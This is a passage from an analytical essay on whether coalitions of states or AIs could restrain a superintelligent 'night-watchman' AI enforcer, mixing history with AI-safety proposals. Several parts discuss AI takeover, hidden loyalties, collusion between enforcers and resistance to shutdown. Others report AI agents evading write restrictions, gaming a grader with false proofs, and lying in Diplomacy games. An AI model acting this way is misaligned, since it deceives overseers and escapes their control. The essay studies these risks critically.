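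Trump at first told reporters that a trade deal with China would be good for Canada, but later threatened Canada with more tariffs if it signed one. About 75% of Canadian exports go to the United States, while about 15% of American exports go to Canada, so Canada would suffer much more from a break in trade. The United States can therefore punish Canada for leaving, as a Cold War patron could punish a client, except that the punishment is economic. *US allies strengthen middle-power ties on fears of longterm isolationism* (Rao, 2026) reported that by September Carney was willing to negotiate an end to the tariff war but still wanted to diversify Canada's trade.

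Asian states are doing something similar. According to Asia Times, Vietnam has bought American F-16 fighters while improving its relations with China, and Japan and South Korea have explored closer economic cooperation with Beijing while keeping their American alliances. Relying on China or Russia to counterbalance Washington is also risky. In November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "peace declaration" from a summit in Shenzhen.

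#### Was it balancing?

Most of this is what political scientists call hedging: a state keeps its main protector but prepares for that protector to fail it or turn on it. Canada, for example, is building ties with Europe while it seeks a trade settlement with Washington. A state balancing against the United States would be unlikely to buy American fighter aircraft, because Washington controls the spare parts and software. Switching protectors would require another protector to be available.

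Experts disagree about where this is heading. In The New Republic's *Donald Trump Has Lit a Global Match* (2026), Walt says that a bullied state can diversify its ties, promise to comply and then fail to do so, or openly refuse. He thinks such responses are becoming more likely because governments have learned that flattering Trump only leads to more demands. Morten Andersen, a Norwegian scholar quoted in the same article, doubts that states are returning to a balance of power against the United States. So far the evidence favours Andersen, but a Europe that insured itself with its own arms industry and a reliable nuclear deterrent could refuse American demands that it now has to accept.

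### Did the allies change American conduct?

Greenland is the best case for thinking that something other than a coalition restrained the United States. Trump dropped the January tariff threat within a week, after European governments had discussed retaliation and American share prices had fallen. After months of quiet negotiation, the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a security agreement in September. The Danish parliament approved it by 109 votes to 0 on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). The agreement keeps Greenland under Danish control and lets the United States expand its existing base and set up new defence areas on the island. Only NATO members may build military installations there.

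Trump did not get Greenland, but he gained a lot by threatening an ally. CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026) reported his announcement that the agreement gave the United States "permanent control over security" there. The United States had held broad military rights in Greenland since 1951, so he may have demanded ownership to get better terms for its bases. If so, the allies' resistance changed less than it seems.

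The allies had less effect on the war with Iran. Spain closed its airspace to American fighters and refuelling aircraft, and Austria, France, Greece, Italy and Switzerland also restricted flights. Britain at first refused to let the United States use Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. British and Canadian officers had already limited the intelligence they shared because they thought that American attacks on civilians in the Caribbean were illegal. These refusals come closer to Pape's description of soft balancing than anything else the allies did, although disapproval of the particular attacks explains them just as well. They made the war harder for the United States to fight but did not prevent it. In seven weeks, American forces probably used more than a quarter of their Tomahawk missiles and half of their Patriot and THAAD interceptors.

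### Which restraints needed a rival?

American voters could punish their government without a foreign rival. In November 2026 they gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress. PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates* (2026) linked the result to high prices after the Iran war and to Trump's tariffs. Trump accepted that the war had cost his party seats but said he didn't regret it, according to Xinhua's *How will midterm election results affect U.S. foreign policy?* (2026). Congress had already voted on seven resolutions about the war and passed two. The new majority can refuse to fund the war, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

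Elections can also take a long time to change policy. In 2006 voters angry about Iraq gave Congress to the Democrats, but two months later Bush announced that he was sending more troops, and the last American troops didn't leave until December 2011. People abroad can't vote in American elections, so those elections protect them only when an abuse also hurts or offends Americans; in 2026, for example, the price of petrol probably influenced more voters than Iranian deaths did.

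The courts acted faster on trade. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs that Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law, although he kept other tariffs in place. The companies that challenged the broad tariffs were protecting their own profits, but foreign exporters benefited too.

The difficulty of occupation also restrained Washington. Iraq had no great-power ally after 2003, although the insurgents had some outside help, including Iranian weapons for Shia militias. Almost 4,500 American soldiers still died there, and later presidents were much less willing to occupy a large country. This restraint did not prevent the invasion itself, because American leaders had expected a short and cheap occupation.

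The need for allied cooperation restrains the United States, but that need depends partly on having a rival. It uses European bases to deter Russia and to reach the Middle East, so it would have less reason to please its hosts if it had no enemies in either place. It also needs their airfields, ports and intelligence because its own forces can't be everywhere, but an AI enforcer might not have that limit. The institutions through which the United States bound itself also owe a lot to rivalry, since it founded NATO and many of its other close partnerships when it wanted allies against the Soviet Union.

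A few protections disappeared almost completely with the Soviet Union. Weak governments could no longer expect a second superpower to offer them better terms than the first, or to arm them if the first cut them off. In November 1990, Yemen voted against the Security Council resolution authorising force against Iraq, and the United States then cancelled about $70 million in aid to Yemen. Egypt and India had often turned to Moscow to make up such losses, but by then the Soviet Union was itself asking the West for money.

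## Would any coalition be possible against a superintelligent enforcer?

The United States had no equal after 1991, but it needed foreign airfields, lost thousands of soldiers in Iraq and couldn't stop China from growing. A night-watchman AI might have none of these limits. The two main proposals for such an AI would give it a short list of duties but also have it keep everyone else too weak to challenge it.

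### What powers would a night-watchman AI have?

The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the term "night-watchman state" for a government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, applies the idea to relations between countries. He imagines the United States and China racing to build superintelligence after engineers have learned to make AI systems reliably do what they should. The two powers agree to build one AI to keep the peace. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

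Forethought raises a different problem, which is distance. If one galaxy attacked another, the neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, too late to help. Past empires apparently held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the length of a voyage from England to Australia. Forethought would therefore send an enforcer with every colony to prevent offences.

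| | Neyman's night watchman | Forethought's night watchman |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism | Prevent the theft of others' resources, the destruction of the universe and suffering on an astronomical scale |
| Surveillance | Enough to spot preparations for war or bioterrorism | Probably every large industrial site, and the use of computing power |
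| Rival AIs | Block the training of any that might compete with it, or audit them | Make sure that each is aligned to it or unable to interfere with it |
| Space | Stop countries from claiming distant resources too early | Stop any probe that doesn't carry a copy of it |
| Resources | Forces from the major powers, and perhaps its own earnings | Perhaps taxes |

Neyman's night watchman would also resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. Other AIs could keep improving, but only after the night watchman improved itself and raised the limit for everyone else.

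The enforcer Forethought proposes would have a decisive strategic advantage in its colony, meaning a lead large enough to defeat all its opponents combined. It would have to be in place before the first dangerous probe left, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower an enforcer that arrived later. So even Forethought doesn't think a superintelligent AI would automatically win.

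Forethought took the idea from a passing remark in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement suggests that probes might have to carry such an AI so that colonies can't seize what belongs to others. Most of its other ideas are about ownership. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, people would receive claims to space resources that they could sell, perhaps after a waiting period, and one option would be to hand out 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

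The supplement also deals with torture and slavery. A comment on *AI 2040* quotes its view that an advanced AI might have to think hard to find "the precise bounds" of these offences. That may well be true, but an AI that both defined and punished the offences would be helping to set the limits of its own power.

### Which conditions for a coalition would survive?

A guarantor's subjects must discover an abuse before they can resist it. Everyone in Thebes could see the Spartan garrison. An AI enforcer could abuse its position much less visibly, for example by approving one country's AI projects quickly and delaying another's, citing a danger that only it was clever enough to assess. The Athenian league paid informers to report Athenians who bought land in allied cities, but a human informer would find it much harder to judge whether a superintelligent AI's security warning was honest.

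The subjects would also have to agree on a response before the enforcer stopped them. Seven Theban exiles could plot in secret, but surveillance that catches a few people making a biological weapon would probably catch a conspiracy of governments. Forethought's enforcer would look for any attempt to weaken its monitoring or enforcement in the future, so planning a coalition could be an offence even if the enforcer had broken the rules first. A short, clear list of rules would at least help the subjects agree that the enforcer had broken them.

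Both proposals deal with joint strength directly. In the six-city example, a guarantor with a strength of 50 was safe from all the cities, but they could still hope to grow, as Qin and modern China did. Under a night-watchman AI, a country could get richer, but it would need the enforcer's approval to build the one thing that might match it.

Coalition members would also struggle to trust their advisers. Zhao and Wei lost their best generals because Qin bribed the officials around their kings. Members of a coalition against an AI enforcer would presumably depend on AI advisers that the enforcer had vetted, and in Forethought's version the most capable advisers might be loyal to the enforcer. No government could be sure that its partners' advisers, or its own, weren't working for the enforcer.

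An outside protector could make up for many of these weaknesses, as Persia's governor in Caria did for the cities that rebelled against Athens in 357 BC. Under Neyman's proposal, no such protector would exist on Earth. In Forethought's version, the nearest star would have its own enforcer, but it would probably be another copy of the same one. Forethought admits that a bug shared by all the copies would be a disaster. Using different designs might reduce this danger, though each extra design could have its own flaw.

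The last option is to leave. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Forethought quotes, once described outer space as a limitless possibility for escape from world politics. Forethought's enforcer would prevent this, because any ship able to found a powerful colony would have to take the enforcer along. People could still move between communities that governed themselves in very different ways. That would let them escape a local government but not the enforcer, just as Gibbon's fugitives from Rome could not have escaped the emperor by moving to another city.

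Bostrom's list of what keeps a failing state from doing unlimited damage helps to separate these two dangers. Bostrom describes five protective processes:

- Other states may overtake it.
- They may invade or intervene.
- Some of its people may emigrate.
- Technology and scientific knowledge may reach it from abroad.
- More successful societies may inspire reform or revolution.

None of these would work against a bad singleton, because there would be no other states. A night-watchman AI would leave countries separate, so four of the five could still work against a bad country, though none would help if the AI itself went bad. Neyman's AI would prevent the other one, invasion. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1978 ended the Khmer Rouge's mass killings, and under this AI the Cambodians would have had to rely on the AI to stop them instead.

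### What happens when a ruler no longer needs its subjects?

Subjects without an army can still restrain their rulers by refusing to work for them. Hobbes, usually seen as a defender of absolute rulers, wrote in *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people." When hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

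*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove this restraint. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials to carry out orders and workers whose output they could tax. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs, a few people could seize a country with little human help.

The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Someone might secretly build an AI to serve one person while it appeared to serve an institution, and that AI could pass on its hidden loyalty to systems it helped design. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. The second danger is especially serious for an AI enforcer, because every country would be trusting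 the same system. Neyman wants the major powers to be able to check that nobody has built in a hidden loyalty.

*Liberty by Design* points out that institutions such as companies, governments and armies now fail if enough people leave, which gives people some power over them even where the law doesn't. Automation would shift that power to whoever runs the institution.

The Qin dynasty fell because it needed its subjects' labour and took so much of it that they revolted. An enforcer with its own robots, factories and power stations would not have this weakness, but it would also have no reason to conscript people. Rulers have mistreated people largely to get labour, soldiers and taxes from them, and an AI enforcer would not need people for any of these. The greater danger is that it would have little reason to care what happened to people, for example if they lived on land it wanted for its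 power stations.

### How bad would an abuse have to be?

An enforcer doesn't have to be invincible to escape resistance altogether. The resistance threshold, which is the cost of resisting divided by the chance of success, rises without limit as that chance approaches zero, but the harm anyone can suffer is limited. Suppose resisting costs a city 3, and losing everything it values would be a harm of 1,000. Once its chance of success falls to 0.003, the threshold reaches 1,000, and no abuse is bad enough to be worth fighting. If defeat also brings a penalty of 10, this happens once the chance falls to about 0.013.

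This assumes the city has something left to lose. People who expect to die anyway may fight however poor their odds, as some of Qin's subjects did. If the enforcer only destroyed weapons, as Neyman imagines, its subjects would also risk little by resisting, so they might try quite often.

But frequent resistance wouldn't necessarily restrain it. Suppose the enforcer would also lose 1,000 if its subjects defeated it. If an abuse carries a 0.03 chance of defeat, the enforcer's expected loss is 30, which is enough to deter an abuse worth 20 to it. If the chance is 0.003, the expected loss is only 3, too little to deter it. Both night-watchman proposals would deliberately put an AI at the far end of Fiammenghi's curve, where no coalition could win.

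### Hobbes's equality and Hume's helpless creatures

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest," either by a secret plot or by joining others in the same danger. Even the strongest person has to sleep, so nobody is safe without a settlement. Everyone, including the strong, therefore has a reason to accept one.

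In chapter 31, Hobbes also considered what would follow without this equality. He wrote that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit, and that people set up governments by consent only because no such man existed. Hobbes used this to explain God's right to rule, which he based on God's power rather than on his having created us. An AI enforcer with a decisive strategic advantage would be the first thing on Earth to which the argument might apply, since it wouldn't sleep and no plot or confederacy could be expected to kill it.

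Hume drew a gloomier conclusion in section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species of rational creatures among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and they could have no property that we had to respect. In his view, justice arises because people who are roughly equal need rules to live together, so it has no purpose where one side commands and the other obeys.

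Under an unrivalled AI enforcer, we would be Hume's creatures. It might treat us kindly, but we could not insist on it.

Hume's own examples give little reason to expect the strong to be gentle. He wrote that their great superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice, "and even of humanity." Native Americans were hardly helpless. Many had resisted fiercely and signed treaties with Europeans, but Europeans often broke the treaties once they were strong enough.

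His account is more convincing as a prediction about how the strong behave than as a theory of what they owe. Most people think an orphaned baby has a right to its inheritance, even though the baby can't fight for it. But adults made the laws that protect the baby's property, and other adults will enforce them. If a whole species were as weak as the baby, nobody comparable in strength to the strong would be there to protect it.

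Subjects who can't defeat a stronger party can sometimes divide it. Hume thought that men had enough physical force to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women could usually charm individual men into breaking ranks. Subjects would have little chance of dividing a single AI, but they might have a better chance of dividing several.

### Does liberal democracy depend on the same balance?

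If citizens' joint resistance no longer mattered, the sovereign in Weingast's model would lose its selfish reason to respect their rights, even if the constitution still listed them. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power for similar reasons, because human labour soon becomes worthless and the people who can pay for the most computing power get the most capable AI. *How to make the future better* warns that even democracies could well become autocratic once neither the economy nor the army needs people.

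The AI Futures Project thinks the danger could arrive quickly. If an AI company succeeded in making superintelligence obedient, a tiny group, or even one person, might control the only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would then offer this group options, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

Oil states provide a rough test, because a government funded by oil needs less from its people. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway, whose institutions were already old and strong when it found oil, stayed democratic, so something besides a government's need for taxes must protect democracy,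 at least for several decades.

But even Saudi Arabia needs soldiers, police officers and engineers, many of them foreigners. No state has ever managed without people, so the evidence from oil states can show only what happens when a government needs its citizens somewhat less.

### How large would the lead have to be?

A coalition has the least hope against an AI that can defeat everyone else combined, can do so without serious damage to itself, and needs nothing that other people control. There are good reasons to doubt that the first superintelligent AI would meet all three conditions.

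Its lead might be small. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of a race to superintelligence to be far ahead. How much a lead of a few months is worth depends on how fast AI is improving. The table takes an AI that is six months ahead of several equally strong followers, and assumes that the followers coordinate perfectly:

| Time for AI to double in strength | Value of a six-month lead | Followers needed to match it |
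|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times as strong | 2 |
| 6 months | 2 times | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 times | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 times | 64 |

If progress is slow, the followers have an excellent chance of restraining the leader by combining, and time to notice the danger. If strength doubles every month, there probably won't be enough followers in the world to restrain it. AI advisers could help the followers coordinate. In the six-city example, this would raise their joint strength from 48 to 60, but that is a small gain against an opponent 64 times as strong as each of them.

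Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenders will also have better technology. AI 2027 is an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, and in one of its endings a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin complained that the AI in this story becomes almost godlike while everybody else's defences hardly change. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect viruses. He also expected AI to help defenders find and fix the software flaws that hackers exploit, and thought that people could use their own AI assistants to resist manipulation.

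Buterin's objection is a good reply to the idea that the leading AI could easily kill or subdue everyone, but it works less well against an AI enforcer that is already in place. Buterin assumes that the second-strongest AI is free to help the defenders, whereas a night-watchman AI would have audited that AI or stopped its creators from training it. People could probably keep their air filters, but they would have trouble keeping anything that hid them from surveillance or protected a rival AI from inspection.

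#### When a huge lead isn't enough

A country could dominate space launch without gaining a decisive advantage over its rivals. In Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. Rivals could still jam or hack American satellites, blind them with ground-based lasers, or attack launch sites.

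*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates the cost of keeping rivals out of space. Occupying the best orbits and lunar sites would add only $49–73 billion to a rival's costs, or about 5–7% of a presence in space costing $1 trillion. Shooting down rockets during launch would work better. The interceptors might cost $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford this, since estimates for its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, are around $1.2 trillion over the same period. But the calculation covers only today's fixed launch sites, and a country with nuclear weapons could threaten war if anyone shot down its rockets.

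Nuclear weapons are the main reason that being stronger than everyone else combined may not be enough. The United States spends far more on its military than Russia does, but it can't attack Russia without risking the loss of its own cities, which a human government would consider a defeat. An AI enforcer might care less about losing cities, and copies of it could survive elsewhere, but it would still need some of its data centres and power stations. To meet the second requirement, it would have to find and disable nearly all the nuclear weapons that could destroy those facilities, including those on submarines.

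#### The early dependence on people

A new AI enforcer would run on chips and electricity that people supplied, and in Neyman's proposal the major powers might give it its first weapons. At that stage, the powers could still hope to restrain it by cutting off its supplies. How long that remained possible would depend mostly on how soon robots could mine, build and repair things without human help. Until then, a superintelligent AI might design a better chip very quickly, but it would still need people to build the factory.

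The restraint would weaken as the enforcer acquired its own resources, which Neyman would let it do by taking part in the world economy. Athens kept its promises to its allies better while it needed them against Sparta. If an AI enforcer behaved well in its first years, we couldn't tell from its conduct whether it would continue to do so or was only waiting until it no longer needed us.

The best opportunity for a coalition comes before anyone switches the enforcer on. Each major power could then refuse to take part, and the others would have to offer it acceptable terms. One reader of Neyman's essay observed that countries now bargain knowing that war is the last resort, so if an AI abolished war, a great deal would depend on what replaced it. Small countries would have much less influence over what replaced it. Neyman thinks the other major powers might have to let China invade Taiwan to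 get China's consent.

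## Could several AI systems check one another?

China and the United States might refuse to trust a single AI enforcer, because each would fear that the other had built a hidden loyalty into it. They could instead have two enforcers of similar strength, each able to resist the other, or one enforcer divided into parts that must agree before it can act. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests both as variations on its main plan.

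### Paired and divided enforcers

In the paired version, a Chinese night watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and an American one would oversee everyone else. Neyman leaves open how the two would settle a disagreement. If the American AI tried to stop China from invading Taiwan, for example, the Chinese AI might try to stop the American one.

Small countries would have little choice under this plan. France would answer to the Chinese AI, and Vietnam to the American one. A reader of the essay suggested separate jurisdictions with free movement between them, so that people could choose their night watchman. That would bring back a form of switching protectors. But Cold War patrons competed for clients because they wanted bases and allies, and an AI that needed nothing from people would have no such reason to compete for them.

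It would also be hard to keep two fast-improving AIs equal. If both doubled in strength every month, delaying one's upgrade by a month would leave its rival twice as strong. They would probably have to upgrade at the same time and inspect each other's new versions, and the inspections might reveal weaknesses that the other could attack.

In the divided version, one system would decide how to keep the peace, a second would check that the decision was within the enforcer's remit, and a third would carry it out. Neyman compares this to the three branches of the American government. The Athenian league had no such check to support its ban on garrisons.

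The checking system could only veto what the deciding system proposed, so it could do nothing if the deciding system ignored an invasion of Poland. The system that carried out decisions would hold all the weapons, so it could act without permission. Several systems could share the weapons and act only together, but then any of them could block a justified operation. If three systems must agree and each wrongly refuses 5% of the time, independently of the others, they would block about 14% of justified operations.

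### Would there be several AIs of similar strength?

Paired enforcers need two comparable AIs, and there are decent reasons to expect them. Training a new model takes months, so an AI with a six-month lead might improve itself only once or twice before its rivals started doing the same. Each improvement may also be harder than the last, because developers have had to keep multiplying computing power to get similar gains. Even a very capable AI would have to wait for new chip factories and power stations.

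The leader would also have to turn its lead into control before the others caught up. Hacking is probably the fastest way, since the leader could delete its rivals' models or quietly corrupt their training. But AIs almost as capable as the leader would be guarding the rivals' computers. Winning political power or buying up the world's chips would probably take longer than the lead lasted.

If no AI got too far ahead, the others could combine against the strongest. People who play strategy games such as Civilization often do this, because they can see who is winning and talk to one another instantly. AIs could communicate at least as well. But players care about little except winning, whereas an AI might accept a bribe to stay neutral, as Charles II of England did.

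AIs might also be better than people at building empires. Human empires stopped growing partly because generals rebelled and officials stole the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general, so a small lead might keep growing for much longer. If one AI controlled access to space, it could claim most of the resources beyond Earth even if its rivals survived here. A world of many AIs could later end up with only one, which would be unlikely to let rivals return.

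A balance among AIs would not necessarily protect people either. Suppose two AIs start out equally strong, but one spends some of its resources on human welfare and grows by 9% a year, while the other spends nothing on people and grows by 10%. After a century, the second will be about two and a half times as strong as the first. People would be much safer if most of the strongest AIs cared about them, because those AIs could combine against one that didn't.

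### Is shared superintelligence stable?

The essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that a balance among superintelligent AIs would not last. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but a superintelligent AI could invent new weapons and build a stronger AI. Any new weapon could upset the balance, and whoever struck first might win. The essay also argues that defenders probably could not prepare for every weapon in advance, so someone would have to monitor every factory and data centre closely enough to stop people from making them. Whoever did this would have the concentrated power that the balance was meant to prevent.

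This is a strong argument against giving superintelligence to millions of people, because one vicious person would be enough. It is a weaker argument against having two or three enforcers, which could jointly stop everyone else from making such weapons. According to the essay, leading projects are likely to sabotage their rivals, but it is fairly plausible that the United States and China could develop AI in parallel if nuclear weapons deterred each from sabotaging the other. It also suggests a way to separate surveillance from power. AIs that anyone could verify might answer narrow security questions, such as whether a factory was making weapons, and keep everything else they saw private.

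If the world can't slow down, the essay favors letting one person or a small group control superintelligence. It puts the chance of a good outcome under a single ruler at 90–99%, on the theory that people become kinder once they no longer fear rivals. No ruler has ever been that secure, so there is no direct evidence for this. One reader compared it to arguing that "the real dictatorship has never been tried." Fear of assassins hardly explains everything Gibbon's bad emperors did.

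### Could the enforcers collude?

Two enforcers might choose to share power instead of restraining each other. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent collusion among superintelligent systems without making them less intelligent. To deceive people together, the systems would need compatible aims, a way to communicate and some reason to trust one another. Designers can make these conditions harder to meet by training the systems differently, giving them narrow tasks, limiting their messages, erasing their memories between tasks and rewarding any system that exposes another's deception. Every system able to expose the deception would have to join it, so adding more systems of different kinds makes collusion harder.

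Drexler also recommends "open agencies," in which AI systems with different roles do complex work together under human guidance, as an alternative to one opaque agent. A divided enforcer could be built on similar lines. One objection is that splitting up the work either leaves each part too weak to be useful or puts a dangerously capable AI in one of them. Drexler replies that in his argument about collusion "there's no assumption that intelligence must be limited," so a part may be dangerous by itself as long as the other parts won't help it.

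That answers the objection, but Drexler's safeguards are better suited to AIs that answer questions than to AIs that govern. Two enforcers overseeing each other would have to communicate, remember each other's actions and deal with each other for decades, all of which would also help them collude.

It may also be hard to stop AIs from communicating. *Import AI 472*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes some 18,000 posts that AI agents left on an obscure German wiki in June 2026. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were supposed to read the internet but not write on it, yet they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. These agents had similar tasks and probably similar training, so they had more reason to cooperate than Drexler's varied systems would.

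#### Merger by bargain

The enforcers might also merge openly. Suppose two equally strong enforcers are competing for resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that. Each can expect 40 from fighting but would get 50 from merging and sharing equally. If one has a 70% chance of winning, it can expect 56 from a war and its rival 24, so both would prefer to divide the resources 70 to 30. Whatever the odds, both do better by merging if they can trust the deal.

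Human states can seldom trust one another enough to merge, and in Wagner's model this distrust helps protect the weaker ones. Two AIs might overcome it by jointly designing a successor that pursued both their aims, weighted by each AI's strength. They could inspect the successor thoroughly before handing over their weapons. The merger would put their subjects back under a single enforcer, and nobody would be strong enough to enforce a ban on it.

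### The partitions of Poland

Enforcers could also remain rivals and keep the peace between themselves by dividing up what belonged to the weak. Russia, Prussia and Austria did this to Poland. In 1768 Catherine the Great of Russia guaranteed Poland's constitution and territory. Polish nobles then rebelled against Russian influence, and the Ottomans declared war on Russia. Russia's victories alarmed Austria. Frederick II of Prussia, who was allied to Russia, had long wanted Polish land and did not want to be drawn into a war between Russia and Austria. He proposed that all three powers take territory from Poland, which had attacked none of them.

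They divided it in three stages. The areas are approximate:

| | Russia | Prussia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | Eastern Belarus and part of Livonia (92,000 km²) | Polish Prussia, without Danzig and Thorn (36,000 km²) | Galicia (83,000 km²) |
| 1793 | Minsk and much of Ukraine west of the Dnieper (250,000 km²) | Danzig, Thorn and Poznań (58,000 km²) | Nothing |
| 1795 | Most of Lithuania, Courland and western Volhynia (120,000 km²) | Warsaw and land to its north and east (48,000 km²) | Kraków and Lublin (47,000 km²) |
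| Share of the total | 63% | 19% | 18% |

After the first partition, Poland tried to switch protectors. In 1790 it signed an alliance with Prussia, which promised to help if another power attacked. The next year Poland adopted a constitution that would have made its government much stronger. Russia invaded in 1792. Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking Polish territory. A Polish uprising failed in 1794, and Russia, Prussia and Austria then divided what was left. Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

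The balance of power worked quite well for Russia, Prussia and Austria, which partitioned Poland without going to war with one another over it. Each let the others expand because it was expanding too. Two AI enforcers could make similar bargains. For instance, the American AI might let China take Taiwan if the Chinese AI let the United States take Greenland. A written list of protected borders would make such a bargain obvious, but Poland's borders were clear too, and Poland had nobody else to turn to for help.

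### Systems that fail alike

Several AIs are a good safeguard only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems check an enforcer's decisions, and each misses 10% of abuses. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one abuse in a thousand. But if a shared flaw makes them all miss the same 5% of abuses, at least fifty times as many will get through.

Will Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that AI agents working on the same task may start to misbehave in the same way. He also finds that safety measures that work for single agents often fail for groups. In one recent case, hackers got around safeguards by splitting an attack into small tasks for several AI agents. An enforcer made up of several AI systems has a similar weakness, because each system might approve a step that looked harmless without seeing what the steps added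 up to.

American and Chinese enforcers would probably share fewer flaws than two copies of the same system. But AI companies in both countries use similar methods and train their models on much of the same text. Giving the checking system a different design, different training and its own sources of information would help more than adding another copy.

### One hundred AI mathematicians

In 2026 Google DeepMind accidentally tested whether AI agents can police one another. Clark describes the experiment, in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to solve 71 mathematics problems. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read every accepted solution in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating and said that any attempt to bypass the automatic grader would earn nothing.

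After about an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to get false proofs past the grader. Others copied the method, and in the next 27 minutes the grader accepted the group's proofs for the remaining 34.

| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% |
| Hesitated at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

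Some of the agents that changed their minds had seen false proofs enter the library and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Honest work had also become pointless, because the problem was closed to everyone else once the grader accepted a solution. An agent could spend a long time on a real proof and lose the credit to an agent that had submitted a fake one.

The objectors outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14. They filed reports, posted public warnings, suggested repairs to the grader and asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit. One stopped work in protest. None of this helped, because the objectors couldn't remove false proofs or penalise the agents that submitted them, and nobody was reading the reports at the time. DeepMind's researchers recommend giving such agents ways to settle disputes and impose gradually stronger penalties, along with channels that people and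 other agents can inspect.

This experiment is only weak evidence about superintelligent enforcers. The agents were much less capable, and they competed for credit in mathematics, not control of countries. Copies of one model behaved in four different ways, so identical AIs don't always fail together.

Two of the problems would still matter for enforcers. All 100 agents depended on one grader, and a divided enforcer might likewise depend on one checking system. If that system had a flaw, honest behaviour by the other parts might not make up for it. The cheating also ended sooner than most governments could call a meeting. AIs that check an enforcer would therefore need the power to stop an abuse immediately, and they could misuse that power.

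### Do AI agents combine against a leader?

Researchers have also had language models play games of war and alliance. Of these studies, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing balancing. It uses the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate in private and then move their armies all at once. The other players' opinion of a power usually fell as its army grew, as we would expect if AIs balance. But the caption of one chart instead describes the leader growing more hostile to everyone else. Lower opinions of the leader also don't show that the other players joined forces to attack it.

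The leader could also avoid hostility. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with the other players while building a large army. It clearly beat Kimi-K2, another strong model, when the players could not send messages, but the two did about equally well when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations made o3 reluctant to take land from its allies. If so, diplomacy restrained a strong player a little. Kimi-K2 was aggressive towards weak opponents and much more careful with strong ones.

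These models would have had trouble trusting one another in a coalition. The four models the researchers tracked broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. They kept most promises not to attack or interfere but broke about two-thirds or more of their promises to support another player's units. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, since the models often gave orders that the rules did not allow.

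In another test, the other six powers all began as Turkey's enemies, and Turkey had one round of messages to win them over. Lies worked 11% of the time and a fake official command 31%. One small model, Mistral-Small, played all six members of the hostile coalition, so a trick that worked on one could work on the rest.

Other experiments suggest that AI agents can unite against a player, though not necessarily the strongest one. In the voting games in *SocialGym* (2026), after a model called on the others to vote a player out, 65% of their votes went to that player, compared with 24% by chance. A persuasive leader could use such calls to turn the group against the rival it feared most, as Qin turned the other Chinese states against Qi.

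Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave the agents no way to form alliances. In each round they could attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. An agent did best by attacking while the others did nothing. Each version of the game ran 80 times, with four different models:

| Version | Games that ended in war |
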